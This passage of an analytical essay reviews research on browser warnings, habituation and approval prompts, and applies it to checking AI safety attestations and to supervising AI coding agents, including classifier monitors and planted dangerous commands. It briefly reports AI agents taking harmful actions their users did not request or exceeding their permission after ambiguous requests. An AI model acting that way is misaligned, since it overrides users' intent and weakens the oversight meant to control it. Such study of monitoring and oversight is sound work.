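*Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) describes the tests a browser runs before it loads a page over HTTPS. The website's certificate must lead back to a root key the browser trusts and contain the name of the site the user asked for, and the current date must fall within the certificate's validity period. If any test fails, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of loading the page.

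The tests are there to catch an attacker on the network, who can answer in a bank's place but should not have a certificate for the bank's domain, and so has to present one that fails. A user who continues anyway lets the attacker read and change what passes between them and the bank. Such attacks do occur. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, mention an alleged attack on Facebook users by Syria's telecom ministry, and attacks on users of Google and GitHub in China, all of which set off certificate warnings. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.)

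Certificate warnings result far more often from harmless faults than from attacks. Acer and colleagues studied 361 million error reports that Chrome users volunteered between April 2016 and March 2017, and estimate that such faults were causing hundreds of millions of warnings a month. Their software could find a cause for 62.8% of the reports, with about half of these caused by websites and half by the user's own device or network. On Windows, a third of all reports came from computers whose clocks were wrong. Most of these clocks ran behind, which can make a recently issued certificate appear not yet valid. On Android, 36% came from websites that had left out part of the certificate chain. Wifi login pages and school web filters caused others, and a bug in the antivirus program Avast caused about 1.5 million warnings a week until the company fixed it.

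Important websites were not always better run than others. Of the 100 sites whose own errors produced the most reports, 65 belonged to governments. Acer and colleagues worry that these errors teach people to click through warnings even on the sites where they pay their taxes.

These data cannot show how many real attacks there were, since an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. But they show that a certificate warning is hard to act on because the browser can detect a failed check but usually cannot determine whether the cause is an attack or a computer clock that is wrong because its battery died.

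### In the laboratory

*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), the best-known early experiment, asked 409 people in an online survey what they would do after seeing a certificate warning. Fewer than half said they would continue to the site. It then had 100 people look up information online in a laboratory and showed them warnings as they did so. On their bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which made it harder to continue. On a university library's website, 95% clicked through in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3.

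Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov (2011) repeated the experiment with a more representative group. On the bank's website, 80% clicked through the warning in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. When asked why, 46% said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task, according to *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013). Sotirakopoulos and colleagues concluded that the laboratory setting had inflated the click-through rates in both experiments.

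The bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues supports the suspicion that people with nothing of their own to lose are a poor guide to how people act when they have something at stake. About 63% of participants playing a role with made-up details clicked through its final warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts.

Even so, the laboratory results fitted what many security experts already believed. Akhawe and Felt quote Felten and McGraw's old joke that, given a choice between security and dancing pigs, "the user will pick dancing pigs every time".

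### On people's own computers

Akhawe and Felt tested this belief with 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. They counted malware and phishing warnings as well as certificate warnings. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a list of sites that Google maintained, which had a negligible number of false entries.

| Share of warnings that users clicked through, 2013 | Firefox | Chrome |
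|---|---|---|
| Malware site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work and that security experts should stop treating users as hopeless. They attributed the difference from earlier studies partly to better warnings, since browsers had replaced small pop-up boxes with full pages, and partly to the artificial laboratory conditions of those studies.

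The 33.0% for Firefox is the least reliable figure in the table. It is based on 10,976 warnings shown to people testing pre-release versions, whereas the Chrome figure is based on more than 16 million warnings in the ordinary release. Akhawe and Felt had to use the smaller sample because their original count included warnings inside small frames embedded in other pages, which users may never have noticed. With those included, the rate was only 4.3%. All the data also came from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people click through dialogs more readily than others, in which case the true rates would be somewhat lower.

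The certificate figures are also hard to interpret. Nearly everyone who overrode a malware warning was making a mistake, but many people who overrode a certificate warning were right, because the website was genuine and its certificate had only expired. Chrome's 70.2% override rate therefore does not show that 70% of its users would have continued during a real attack, and Firefox's 33.0% rate does not show that the browser protected the other two-thirds of its users from anything.

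Some users appear to have thought about what the warnings said. Chrome described the specific error on the warning page, and people overrode 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, which kept such details out of the main warning, the type of error made little difference. About a fifth of the Firefox users who opened the dialog for making an exception also unticked a box that would have made it permanent. These figures are better evidence of attention than of good judgment, because Chrome users most often overrode warnings about an untrusted issuer, which Chrome ranked as the most serious of these errors.

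Users also decided quickly. In Chrome, 47% of those who clicked through a warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Hardly anybody looked for an explanation. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". If an AI service puts its explanation of a failed proof behind a link, almost no one is likely to read it.

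### Why Chrome's users overrode more warnings

Chrome users were about twice as likely as Firefox users to click through a certificate warning, a gap of 37 percentage points. Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations, two of which are unrelated to how persuasive the warnings were.

Chrome did not let users click through certificate warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter. Warnings that users could not bypass made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and Akhawe and Felt excluded them from the click-through rates. Firefox's rate therefore included more warnings on sites where people are careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers' rates.

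The browsers also differed in whether they stored a user's exceptions, so the same behavior could produce different click-through rates. Suppose a user comes across two websites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. Firefox stored the exception by default, so it would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten warnings and record 90%.

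*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) measured how much of the gap between Chrome and Firefox came from design by showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. In August 2013, the researchers randomly assigned a small share of users to one of seven versions of the warning and recorded 130,754 warnings. The click-through rate was 67.9% for Chrome's own warning and 56.1% for the Firefox copy. The real Firefox warning ended with an extra dialog that made 15% of people turn back, which could have lowered the rate by another 8 points. Design therefore explained between 12 and 20 points of the gap. Design and the blocked sites could together explain nearly all of it, but only if both estimates are at the top of their ranges.

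Several details that designers had hoped would help had little effect. Some psychologists have found that people behave better near a picture of watching eyes, so three versions of Chrome's warning included a picture. The click-through rate was 68.9% with a policeman, 66.5% with a criminal and 68.8% with a red traffic light. Removing the human figure from the copy of the Firefox warning made no difference, and neither did restyling it in Google's colors. Requiring an extra click discouraged few people, since 98% of those who took the first step to continue also took the second. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues therefore thought the text, layout and choice of default button were the likely reasons the Firefox warning worked better.

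### Steering people without explaining

Google then redesigned its warning, and this time Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the wording and the layout separately. They wanted people to understand the danger and make an informed choice. If that failed, they at least wanted people to leave.

The old headline said that the site's security certificate was not trusted, above a paragraph about certificates issued by unknown entities. The new one read "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. This lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. A bright blue button made leaving the obvious choice, while continuing required clicking "Advanced" and then a plain gray link. The researchers call this use of visual cues to promote the designer's recommended choice "opinionated design".

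Researchers tested the combinations on users of pre-release Chrome in the summer of 2014 and measured the adherence rate, the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the site.

| Text | Layout | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 points, a difference that chance could produce in groups of about 4,000 warnings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. Google released the gray version in August 2014, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% around the end of the year, so the increase probably wasn't due to novelty. Most people saw at most one such warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to it.

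Chrome's new warning text hardly improved understanding. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues collected 7,537 answers from people who had to respond to one survey question before they could read a website. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking their email, and offered two answers, that a hacker might read the email or that the computer might get malware. With the old text, 37.7% chose the first answer, which is correct, and with the new text 49.2% did. Guessing would give 50%, so people did worse than chance with the old text and about as well as chance with the new one.

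Respondents also answered a question about what a hacker might see if they ignored the error on Facebook or on a bank's website. The right answer was the data held on that site, such as bank statements for the bank. With either text, 18% chose the bank statements, while more than 60% thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. People were better at judging whether an attack was likely. They rated a hacker as more of a threat when they were paying bills than when they were watching films, which is sensible because a bank is less likely to have set up its website badly. But they did so with every browser's text, so the new warning was not the reason.

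These surveys showed each text in the same neutral layout, so they tested the wording that Google's users saw but not the blue button. The button probably couldn't have taught anyone where an attacker sits on a network, though. The text explaining the danger barely changed what people did. They responded mostly to the visual design, which did not explain the danger.

Whether that is a good result depends on how often the warning is right. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues could not tell real attacks from false alarms, so they did not know whether adherence was higher or lower during real attacks. Because false alarms were so common, many of the extra people who turned back were probably leaving safe websites. The researchers accepted this, partly to err on the side of caution and partly because losing visitors gives website owners a reason to fix their certificates. They would still have preferred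 people to understand the warning. They also worried that some users would not find the hidden link and would switch to another browser, although they found no complaints from people who had missed it.

Mozilla looked at the same risk when it rewrote Firefox's warning. *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) reports that 22–50% fewer survey respondents said they would try to ignore the new version, and 29–60% fewer said they would open the site in another browser. The survey measured what people intended to do, and the padlock studies suggest that their actual behavior would change less.

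The same methods would probably work for AI proofs. An app that wanted users to discard an answer with a failed proof could make "Ask another service" a large blue button and put "Show the answer anyway" behind a gray link. Many people would click the button without knowing what a guardrail is. But whoever designs the warning chooses which option to highlight. Browser makers gain little when a user visits a dangerous website, whereas a chatbot's developer loses business whenever a user rejects an answer, so it may well highlight "Show the answer anyway" if it designs the warning.

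### Trusting the site more than the warning

People also weigh a warning against what they already think of the website. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi et al., 2014) examined 3.9 million of Chrome's malware warnings from early 2014. Users clicked through 13.1% of warnings about sites they had never visited and 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history. The daily rate reached 54.3% for sites in their history but never exceeded 17.2% for new sites.

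In an accompanying survey of 1,397 people, participants said that a well-known website was unlikely to contain malware and that the warning was probably a mistake. But criminals also break into reputable sites to infect visitors, and Google's list was very rarely wrong.

Familiarity with a site does not fully explain click-through rates, which were no higher on days when more of the blocked sites were ones people knew. One incident suggests that news reports also play a part. In February 2013, attackers compromised an advertising network, and Chrome began to show malware warnings on ABC News and YouTube. Both sites are very familiar, yet the overall click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%. News outlets were reporting the problem and telling people to heed the warning, and anyone who searched for it found others who had seen it too.

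Chrome could have cut the click-through rate to zero by removing the option to continue. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that determined users might then have turned off the protection or opened the site in a browser that did not block it.

Familiarity is likely to be a bigger problem with chatbots than with browsers. Browser warnings often appear on sites the user has never visited, but a chatbot user who sees a failed proof may have used the same service every day for a year, and that experience suggests its answers are fine. If the developer switched off the guardrail last week, the experience is out of date, but the user may not be able to tell from the conversation.

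In a later study, *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they met a real warning. Users had many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, and these varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation. They expect further progress to come from clearing up many small misunderstandings, which is slower than changing a warning's layout. Most users had a reason for their choice, even if it was sometimes a bad one, which counts against the view that they click on anything.

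### When nearly every warning is false

The most common good reason for ignoring a certificate warning is that it is probably a false alarm. A warning about an AI proof would probably be a false alarm too, unless harmless faults were extremely rare. Suppose, for illustration, that someone tampers with 1 answer in 100,000 and the check always catches it, but 1 answer in 1,000 fails its check because of a harmless fault. In a million answers, users would see 10 warnings caused by tampering and about 1,000 caused by faults, so 99% of the warnings would be false.

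The check in this example detects all tampering, so better cryptography would not increase the share of warnings that are genuine. That share depends on how the rate of tampering compares with the rate of faults. To make even half of the warnings genuine, the service would have to cut faults to 1 in 100,000. A fault rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic, since Acer and colleagues cite earlier web research that found a false-warning rate of 1.54%.

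Steering users to heed warnings does not solve this. If 62% of people heeded every warning, as they did after Chrome's redesign, they would avoid about 6 of the 10 bad answers but lose about 620 good ones. With 1 warning in 101 genuine, heeding it makes sense only if a bad answer would do more than about 101 times as much harm as giving up a good one. Someone about to put their savings into a crypto token should stop, but someone who wants a soup recipe can reasonably carry on. A user who mostly asks low-stakes questions will therefore learn that ignoring warnings is usually fine.

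The share of false alarms would also differ between services. Suppose a bank required proofs from outside financial chatbots, and 1 in 1,000 of their answers really was bad. At the same fault rate, half of the warnings would be genuine. This is another reason to begin with the services where cheating is most likely.

### Why software updates would set off false alarms

Software updates can cause false alarms in AI safety attestations, a problem that rarely affects website certificates. A certificate ties a domain name to a key, so a bank can redesign its website without changing its certificate. An attestation relies on a measurement of the guardrail's code, which changes with every edit. A verifier that still has the old reference value will reject every genuine answer.

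Even short delays in distributing reference values can cause many checks to fail. If a developer updated the wrapper once a month and verifiers received the new reference value a day late, the service would run for 12 days a year with a measurement that verifiers would not recognise. About 3.3% of its answers would fail the check, which is 33 times the fault rate in the example above. Getting back to 1 in 1,000 would require a delay of no more than about 44 minutes per update and no faults of any other kind.

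In September 2016, Google began using newly issued certificates at short notice, and Acer and colleagues saw a spike in errors from Windows computers whose slow clocks made these valid certificates appear not yet valid. AI attestations also carry timestamps, so a verifier that checks them on the user's own computer could have the same problem.

Developers can avoid most of these failures by publishing each reference value before they release the update and having verifiers accept both the old and new values for a while. During that overlap, however, an old version with a known flaw would still pass. The overlap also doesn't help if someone independent has to inspect the new code before approving its measurement, because the developer must then either wait for the review or release an update that fails its checks. These problems arise only with updates to the wrapper, not with changes to the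 private agent.

The warning could also be more specific. An update can produce an unfamiliar measurement, but it does not make a signature invalid or change the hash of a particular response, so a failure of either of those checks deserves more suspicion. Acer and colleagues similarly added more specific warnings to Chrome for some causes of certificate errors, along with other fixes, and expected these changes to replace about a quarter of certificate warnings.

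An unfamiliar measurement remains the hardest failure to interpret. A browser can detect that a certificate expired yesterday and report this to the user, but a hash doesn't show whether a developer corrected a spelling mistake or deleted a safety filter. Until somebody reads the new code, a developer who has removed the filter can blame the failed check on a late update, and users who have seen several late updates will have little reason to doubt this explanation.

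## What happens when people must approve many prompts

Most people rarely see certificate warnings, but a proof attached to every AI answer would call for their attention many times a day. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would receive about 7,300 proofs a year, nearly all of them valid. Psychologists have studied how this kind of repetition affects people, and a large experiment in 2026 measured its effect on people supervising an AI agent.

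### How repetition dulls attention

Habituation is the decline in people's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain that the brain forms a model of a thing when a person first sees it and automatically compares later sightings with that model. When they match, the person pays less attention without deciding to. Some of the attention returns after a break. Habituation differs from fatigue, which dulls the response to everything, and from a considered decision to ignore a message that has always been wrong. All three can lead to the same careless click, so they are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory.

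People's attention to repeated warnings declines almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used fMRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow, and found a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual processing areas the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The average number of points their eyes rested on in each warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

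People might look less at a familiar warning and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three working weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students had passed a quiz on these four permissions, and they knew they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many forbidden apps.

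At first the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused only 55%, although they had seen fewer than five warnings a day. No app did any harm, so some students may have learned that the warnings did not matter. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a second group, whose warning kept changing its appearance, also saw no harm from the apps and still refused 76%.

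More than a third of these warnings listed a forbidden permission in plain English, so the students had something to find almost every day. But if 1 AI answer in 100,000 were tampered with, the invented rate used earlier, someone who asked 20 questions a day would get a tampered answer only once in nearly 14 years on average.

Habituation to routine messages can also carry over to a serious one that the person has never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Half saw a security message after their first picture, and the other half first clicked through 14 routine notices about their score. One of the security messages was a permission request that looked much like the notices. About 46% of people allowed it after 14 notices, compared with 25% after none, which made the odds of allowing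 it 2.6 times higher. Messages that looked different from the notices had no such effect. People who saw a picture of a duck instead responded no faster after 14 notices than after none, so fatigue probably wasn't the cause.

If an AI service put "Guardrail attested" under every answer whose proof passed and "Guardrail check failed" in the same place and style under any whose proof failed, users would get used to the first message and learn to overlook the second. It would be better to show nothing when a proof passes. At the fault rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier, a person who gets 20 answers a day would then see a failure message about once every 50 days. Habituation would matter much less, though nearly all of those messages would still be false alarms.

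Constantly changing the design, as in the phone experiment, seems a poor fit for AI proofs. It would draw attention to thousands of messages that don't need it. Users would also find it harder to learn what a genuine badge looks like, which matters when the developer controls the chat window.

### Making people look before they click

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested dialog boxes that block the risky choice until the user waits or does something. In one experiment, 872 people spent up to five minutes dismissing the same box as often as they could. A line of text in the box counted the dismissals. After many repetitions, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With an ordinary box, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared and 61% never did. With boxes that made people wait, swipe the mouse across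 the line or retype it, between 44% and 74% followed it the first time, and retyping worked best.

A replication the following year, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), compared light and heavy repetition. When the box was ordinary, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third under heavy repetition. Some of the special designs also became less effective, but the two that forced people to interact with the text did not.

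An earlier experiment in the 2013 paper was more realistic than paying people to dismiss boxes. The researchers asked people to review online games, and 2,277 of them reached a site that seemed to need new Microsoft software. Some saw an installation box that gave the publisher's name as "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary box, 61% installed the suspicious software and 63% installed the genuine version, so the false name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 32% installed the suspicious software and 60% installed the genuine version.

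Chrome's blue button led people to turn back whether or not they were in danger. Retyping helped people tell bad cases from good ones, which is harder to achieve. But retyping takes time, and even the quicker swiping design added three or four seconds after practice. People won't retype a 96-character measurement for something as routine as a soup recipe. A forced pause makes more sense for a rare decision, such as sending money based on an answer whose proof has failed.

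### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked for approval before most of these actions. As with a per-response proof, the user had to make a small safety judgment in the middle of other work, and the right response was nearly always to continue.

Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). About 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts disabled.

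For a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing dangerous.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier 89%. The full breakdown follows from the published counts:

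| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using the testers and the classifier together would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed level. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking faster. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so repetition within the session can explain only a small part of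 the failure. Testers may also have brought the habit from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test could do damage.

Anthropic had offered review by the classifier, which it calls auto mode, as an option since March. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). On 22 October it announced that auto mode would, from the following week, be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

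### Does the experiment justify the change?

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because careful and careless people alike would approve nearly all commands if most were harmless. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of them. Only responses to the planted commands can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, and the people who saw those commands were paid testers.

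The testers were not risking their own projects. In the bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues, role-players were less careful than people using their own accounts, so programmers protecting their own work would probably catch more dangerous commands. But even if those programmers were three times as likely as the testers to catch one, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

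Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, which is more useful if it can work for hours without stopping, and business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, according to the announcement. Anthropic also built the classifier, which might have done worse on a harder set of commands. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is 75 percentage points, and these problems seem unlikely to explain most of it.

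The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, which would make the percentages differ even if both modes were equally safe.

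So the experiment is good evidence for replacing the average person's clicking with a classifier, but much weaker evidence for replacing a careful reviewer. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action.

Ordinary people given the raw proofs behind AI attestations would probably do worse than the testers, because a hash, unlike a command, is unreadable even to a programmer. Their task could be easier if a program labeled failed proofs for them, since the testers had to spot the danger themselves in an ordinary-looking prompt.

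### Why people examined plans

Claude Code can also ask users to approve a plan for a whole task. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is probably right, but the figures exaggerate the difference in care. Someone may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different feature or a simpler design. Plans give people more to disagree with, so a higher rejection rate would be normal even if people read plans and permission requests equally carefully.

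Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information (some reports involved both). Prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. A plan describes the intended result in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted.

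Timing probably matters too. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they are thinking about the task as a whole, whereas permission prompts arrive during the work, dozens or hundreds of times a day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user must then both get something done with the agent and supervise it. Each approval moves the task forward, so a user in a hurry has a reason to neglect supervision. Nobody has tested how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between plans and commands.

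If people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, asking them about fewer actions can be safer than asking about all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, but it has no human data. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, and a person catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If asked about all 200, the person would catch the dangerous command 8% of the time. Now suppose software picks out the 20 riskiest commands and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time. If asked only about those 20, the person would catch it 15% of the time. That is nearly twice as good but still poor, so the prompts themselves also need to improve.

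Approval prompts are best used for questions that users can answer better than software, such as what they meant by a request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites similar failures, in which automated reviewers let an agent exceed its permission after deliberately ambiguous requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, then ask only about risky actions.

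By this standard, asking users to check a proof under every answer is a bad idea, because the request comes up constantly, few people can read the proofs, and users have no special knowledge of whether a signature is valid. The closest equivalent to a plan would be for users to decide once, when they first connect a financial chatbot to their account, which safety checks its answers must pass and what should happen when one fails. Software could then apply that decision to each proof.

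This would reduce habituation, but it would not give people the knowledge they need to decide. Unlike programmers, who know what they want built, few savers know which fact checker is any good. People may also use a single decision to stop being asked. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic found many of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything.

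### When ignoring a proof is reasonable

People who skip a check may also have judged correctly that it isn't worth their time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about security advice in general. Following the advice costs every user some effort, but it helps only the few who would otherwise become victims. If it lowers a person's yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm would cost them H, then following it is worthwhile only when

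yearly cost of following the advice < Δp × H.

Herley describes an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes 10 hours from each victim. The average loss is six minutes per user a year, so even advice that prevented every attack would be worth following only if it took no more than about one second a day. Following real advice takes much longer. He valued the time of 180 million American internet users at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour, and calculated that one minute a day from each would cost $15.9 billion a year. He put the country's yearly losses from phishing at $60 million, and banks usually refunded the victims. He wrote that strong passwords do help, but that the people giving such advice had treated users' time as free.

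His wage and loss figures are old, but the method works for AI proofs. Suppose that checking a proof takes 10 seconds, enough to open a panel and read a result but far too little for the manual procedure with scripts and hashes. At 20 answers a day, the user spends about 20 hours a year checking. If 1 answer in 100,000 is bad and the check always catches it, each bad answer caught takes about 278 hours of checking. Checking everything would make sense only if a bad answer typically did as much harm as losing about seven working weeks. Very few answers about recipes, holidays or homework could do that much damage, so ignoring their proofs is reasonable. A program that verified the proofs automatically would save most of this time.

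The result is different for someone about to put $20,000 into a crypto token. At Herley's wage, the 10 seconds they spend checking are worth about 4 cents. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the whole sum costs them 20 cents on average, so the check is worth making if a failed result would stop them from investing. On these figures, checking is worthwhile when more than about $4,000 is at stake. The threshold would be much lower for a service with a higher rate of cheating.

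This calculation includes only the benefit to the person who checks. If a user discovered and reported that a service had switched off its fact checker, everyone else on the service would benefit too. Checking can therefore be worthwhile for users as a group even when it isn't worth any one user's time.

A user who followed Herley's reasoning would skip nearly all proofs and check the few that mattered. Habituation makes this difficult, because by the time a question about savings comes up, the user may have skipped thousands of proofs and stopped noticing them. The app could help by asking for a check only when the user is about to move money, and not when they want a recipe.

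## How people treat sources and confidence labels in AI answers

No published study appears to have measured how often ordinary users check safety attestations on AI answers. Designers of these systems still count users among the possible checkers. Jin and colleagues say any user can verify their proof offline, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) names both auditors and users as its verifiers. Both claims are accurate, but they don't show that users actually check.

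The closest substitutes for direct evidence are experiments in which researchers told people that a system was protected or proven, and studies of source links and confidence labels, which chatbots already have. Most of these studies measured what people thought or intended, and a few also recorded what they did.

### Telling people that a system is protected

In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to explain trusted execution environments (TEEs) to people who had never heard of them. In early 2024 they surveyed 966 American adults online, about 93% of whom were unfamiliar with TEEs. Each person imagined joining a medical study and buying a smart home device, both of which would collect their personal data and protect it with a TEE.

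In the first of two surveys, 469 people each read one of 12 short explanations of trusted execution environments (TEEs) and answered ten true-or-false questions. They got 86.5% right on what a TEE can do and 71.5% right on what it cannot. Guessing would give 50%, so if everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, about 73% knew the typical capability and only 43% knew the typical limit. McCall and colleagues point out that the explanations stated the capabilities, but people had to infer most of the limits. A designer who wants users to know what a safety badge doesn't cover should state those limits on the badge or very near it.

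The explanations that worked best avoided technical terms and named a specific threat that the trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents. But understanding more did not make people more willing to take part or buy the device. Whichever explanation they read, about a fifth said they definitely would, and about half said "maybe". Everyone in this survey heard about a TEE, so the result does not show what effect adding one would have. Many participants also asked about things the explanations did not cover, including what guarantee they had that the TEE would work as described. Attestation is meant to answer that question, yet only 4 of the 36 published explanations that the researchers had collected beforehand mentioned it.

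*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a safety badge on AI advice than that privacy study did. It asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no further information. A second was told that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their preferences into account. A fourth had a human adviser.

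Such a proof can establish, for example, that a cautious customer will never receive a risky portfolio, whatever else the customer enters. This is a much stronger guarantee than a guardrail attestation provides, but neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on people's trust or on how much they invested. The information did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. The median investment was about 30% higher with the proven adviser, but Tausch and colleagues report this only as a descriptive difference, and their abstract gives the amounts inconsistently. People's trust depended far more on whether the imaginary investment then made or lost money.

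In an earlier survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, people rated a formal verification seal for AI as more important than seals for transparency or training data. People may sincerely value such a seal when a researcher asks about it but give it little weight when deciding what to do with their money. Nobody in either experiment had a proof to check, so the results bear on whether a badge would attract users, not on how many would click it.

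### What people say about checking

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) directly asked 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month about checking its answers. 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The paper was published in October 2026, but its data are from the spring and early summer of 2025, when chatbots made more mistakes.

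People most often checked a chatbot's answers by searching online, looking at the sources it gave, and seeing what other people had written. Few asked the chatbot how confident it was. When Warren and colleagues asked why people checked, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% said they wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important.

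The 94.7% is a share of people, and the share of answers that get checked could be far lower. If everyone checked a random 1% of the answers they received, about 95% of people would have checked at least one after 300 answers. Those people could truthfully say that they verified some of the time, even though a dishonest service would still get 99 of every 100 answers past its users.

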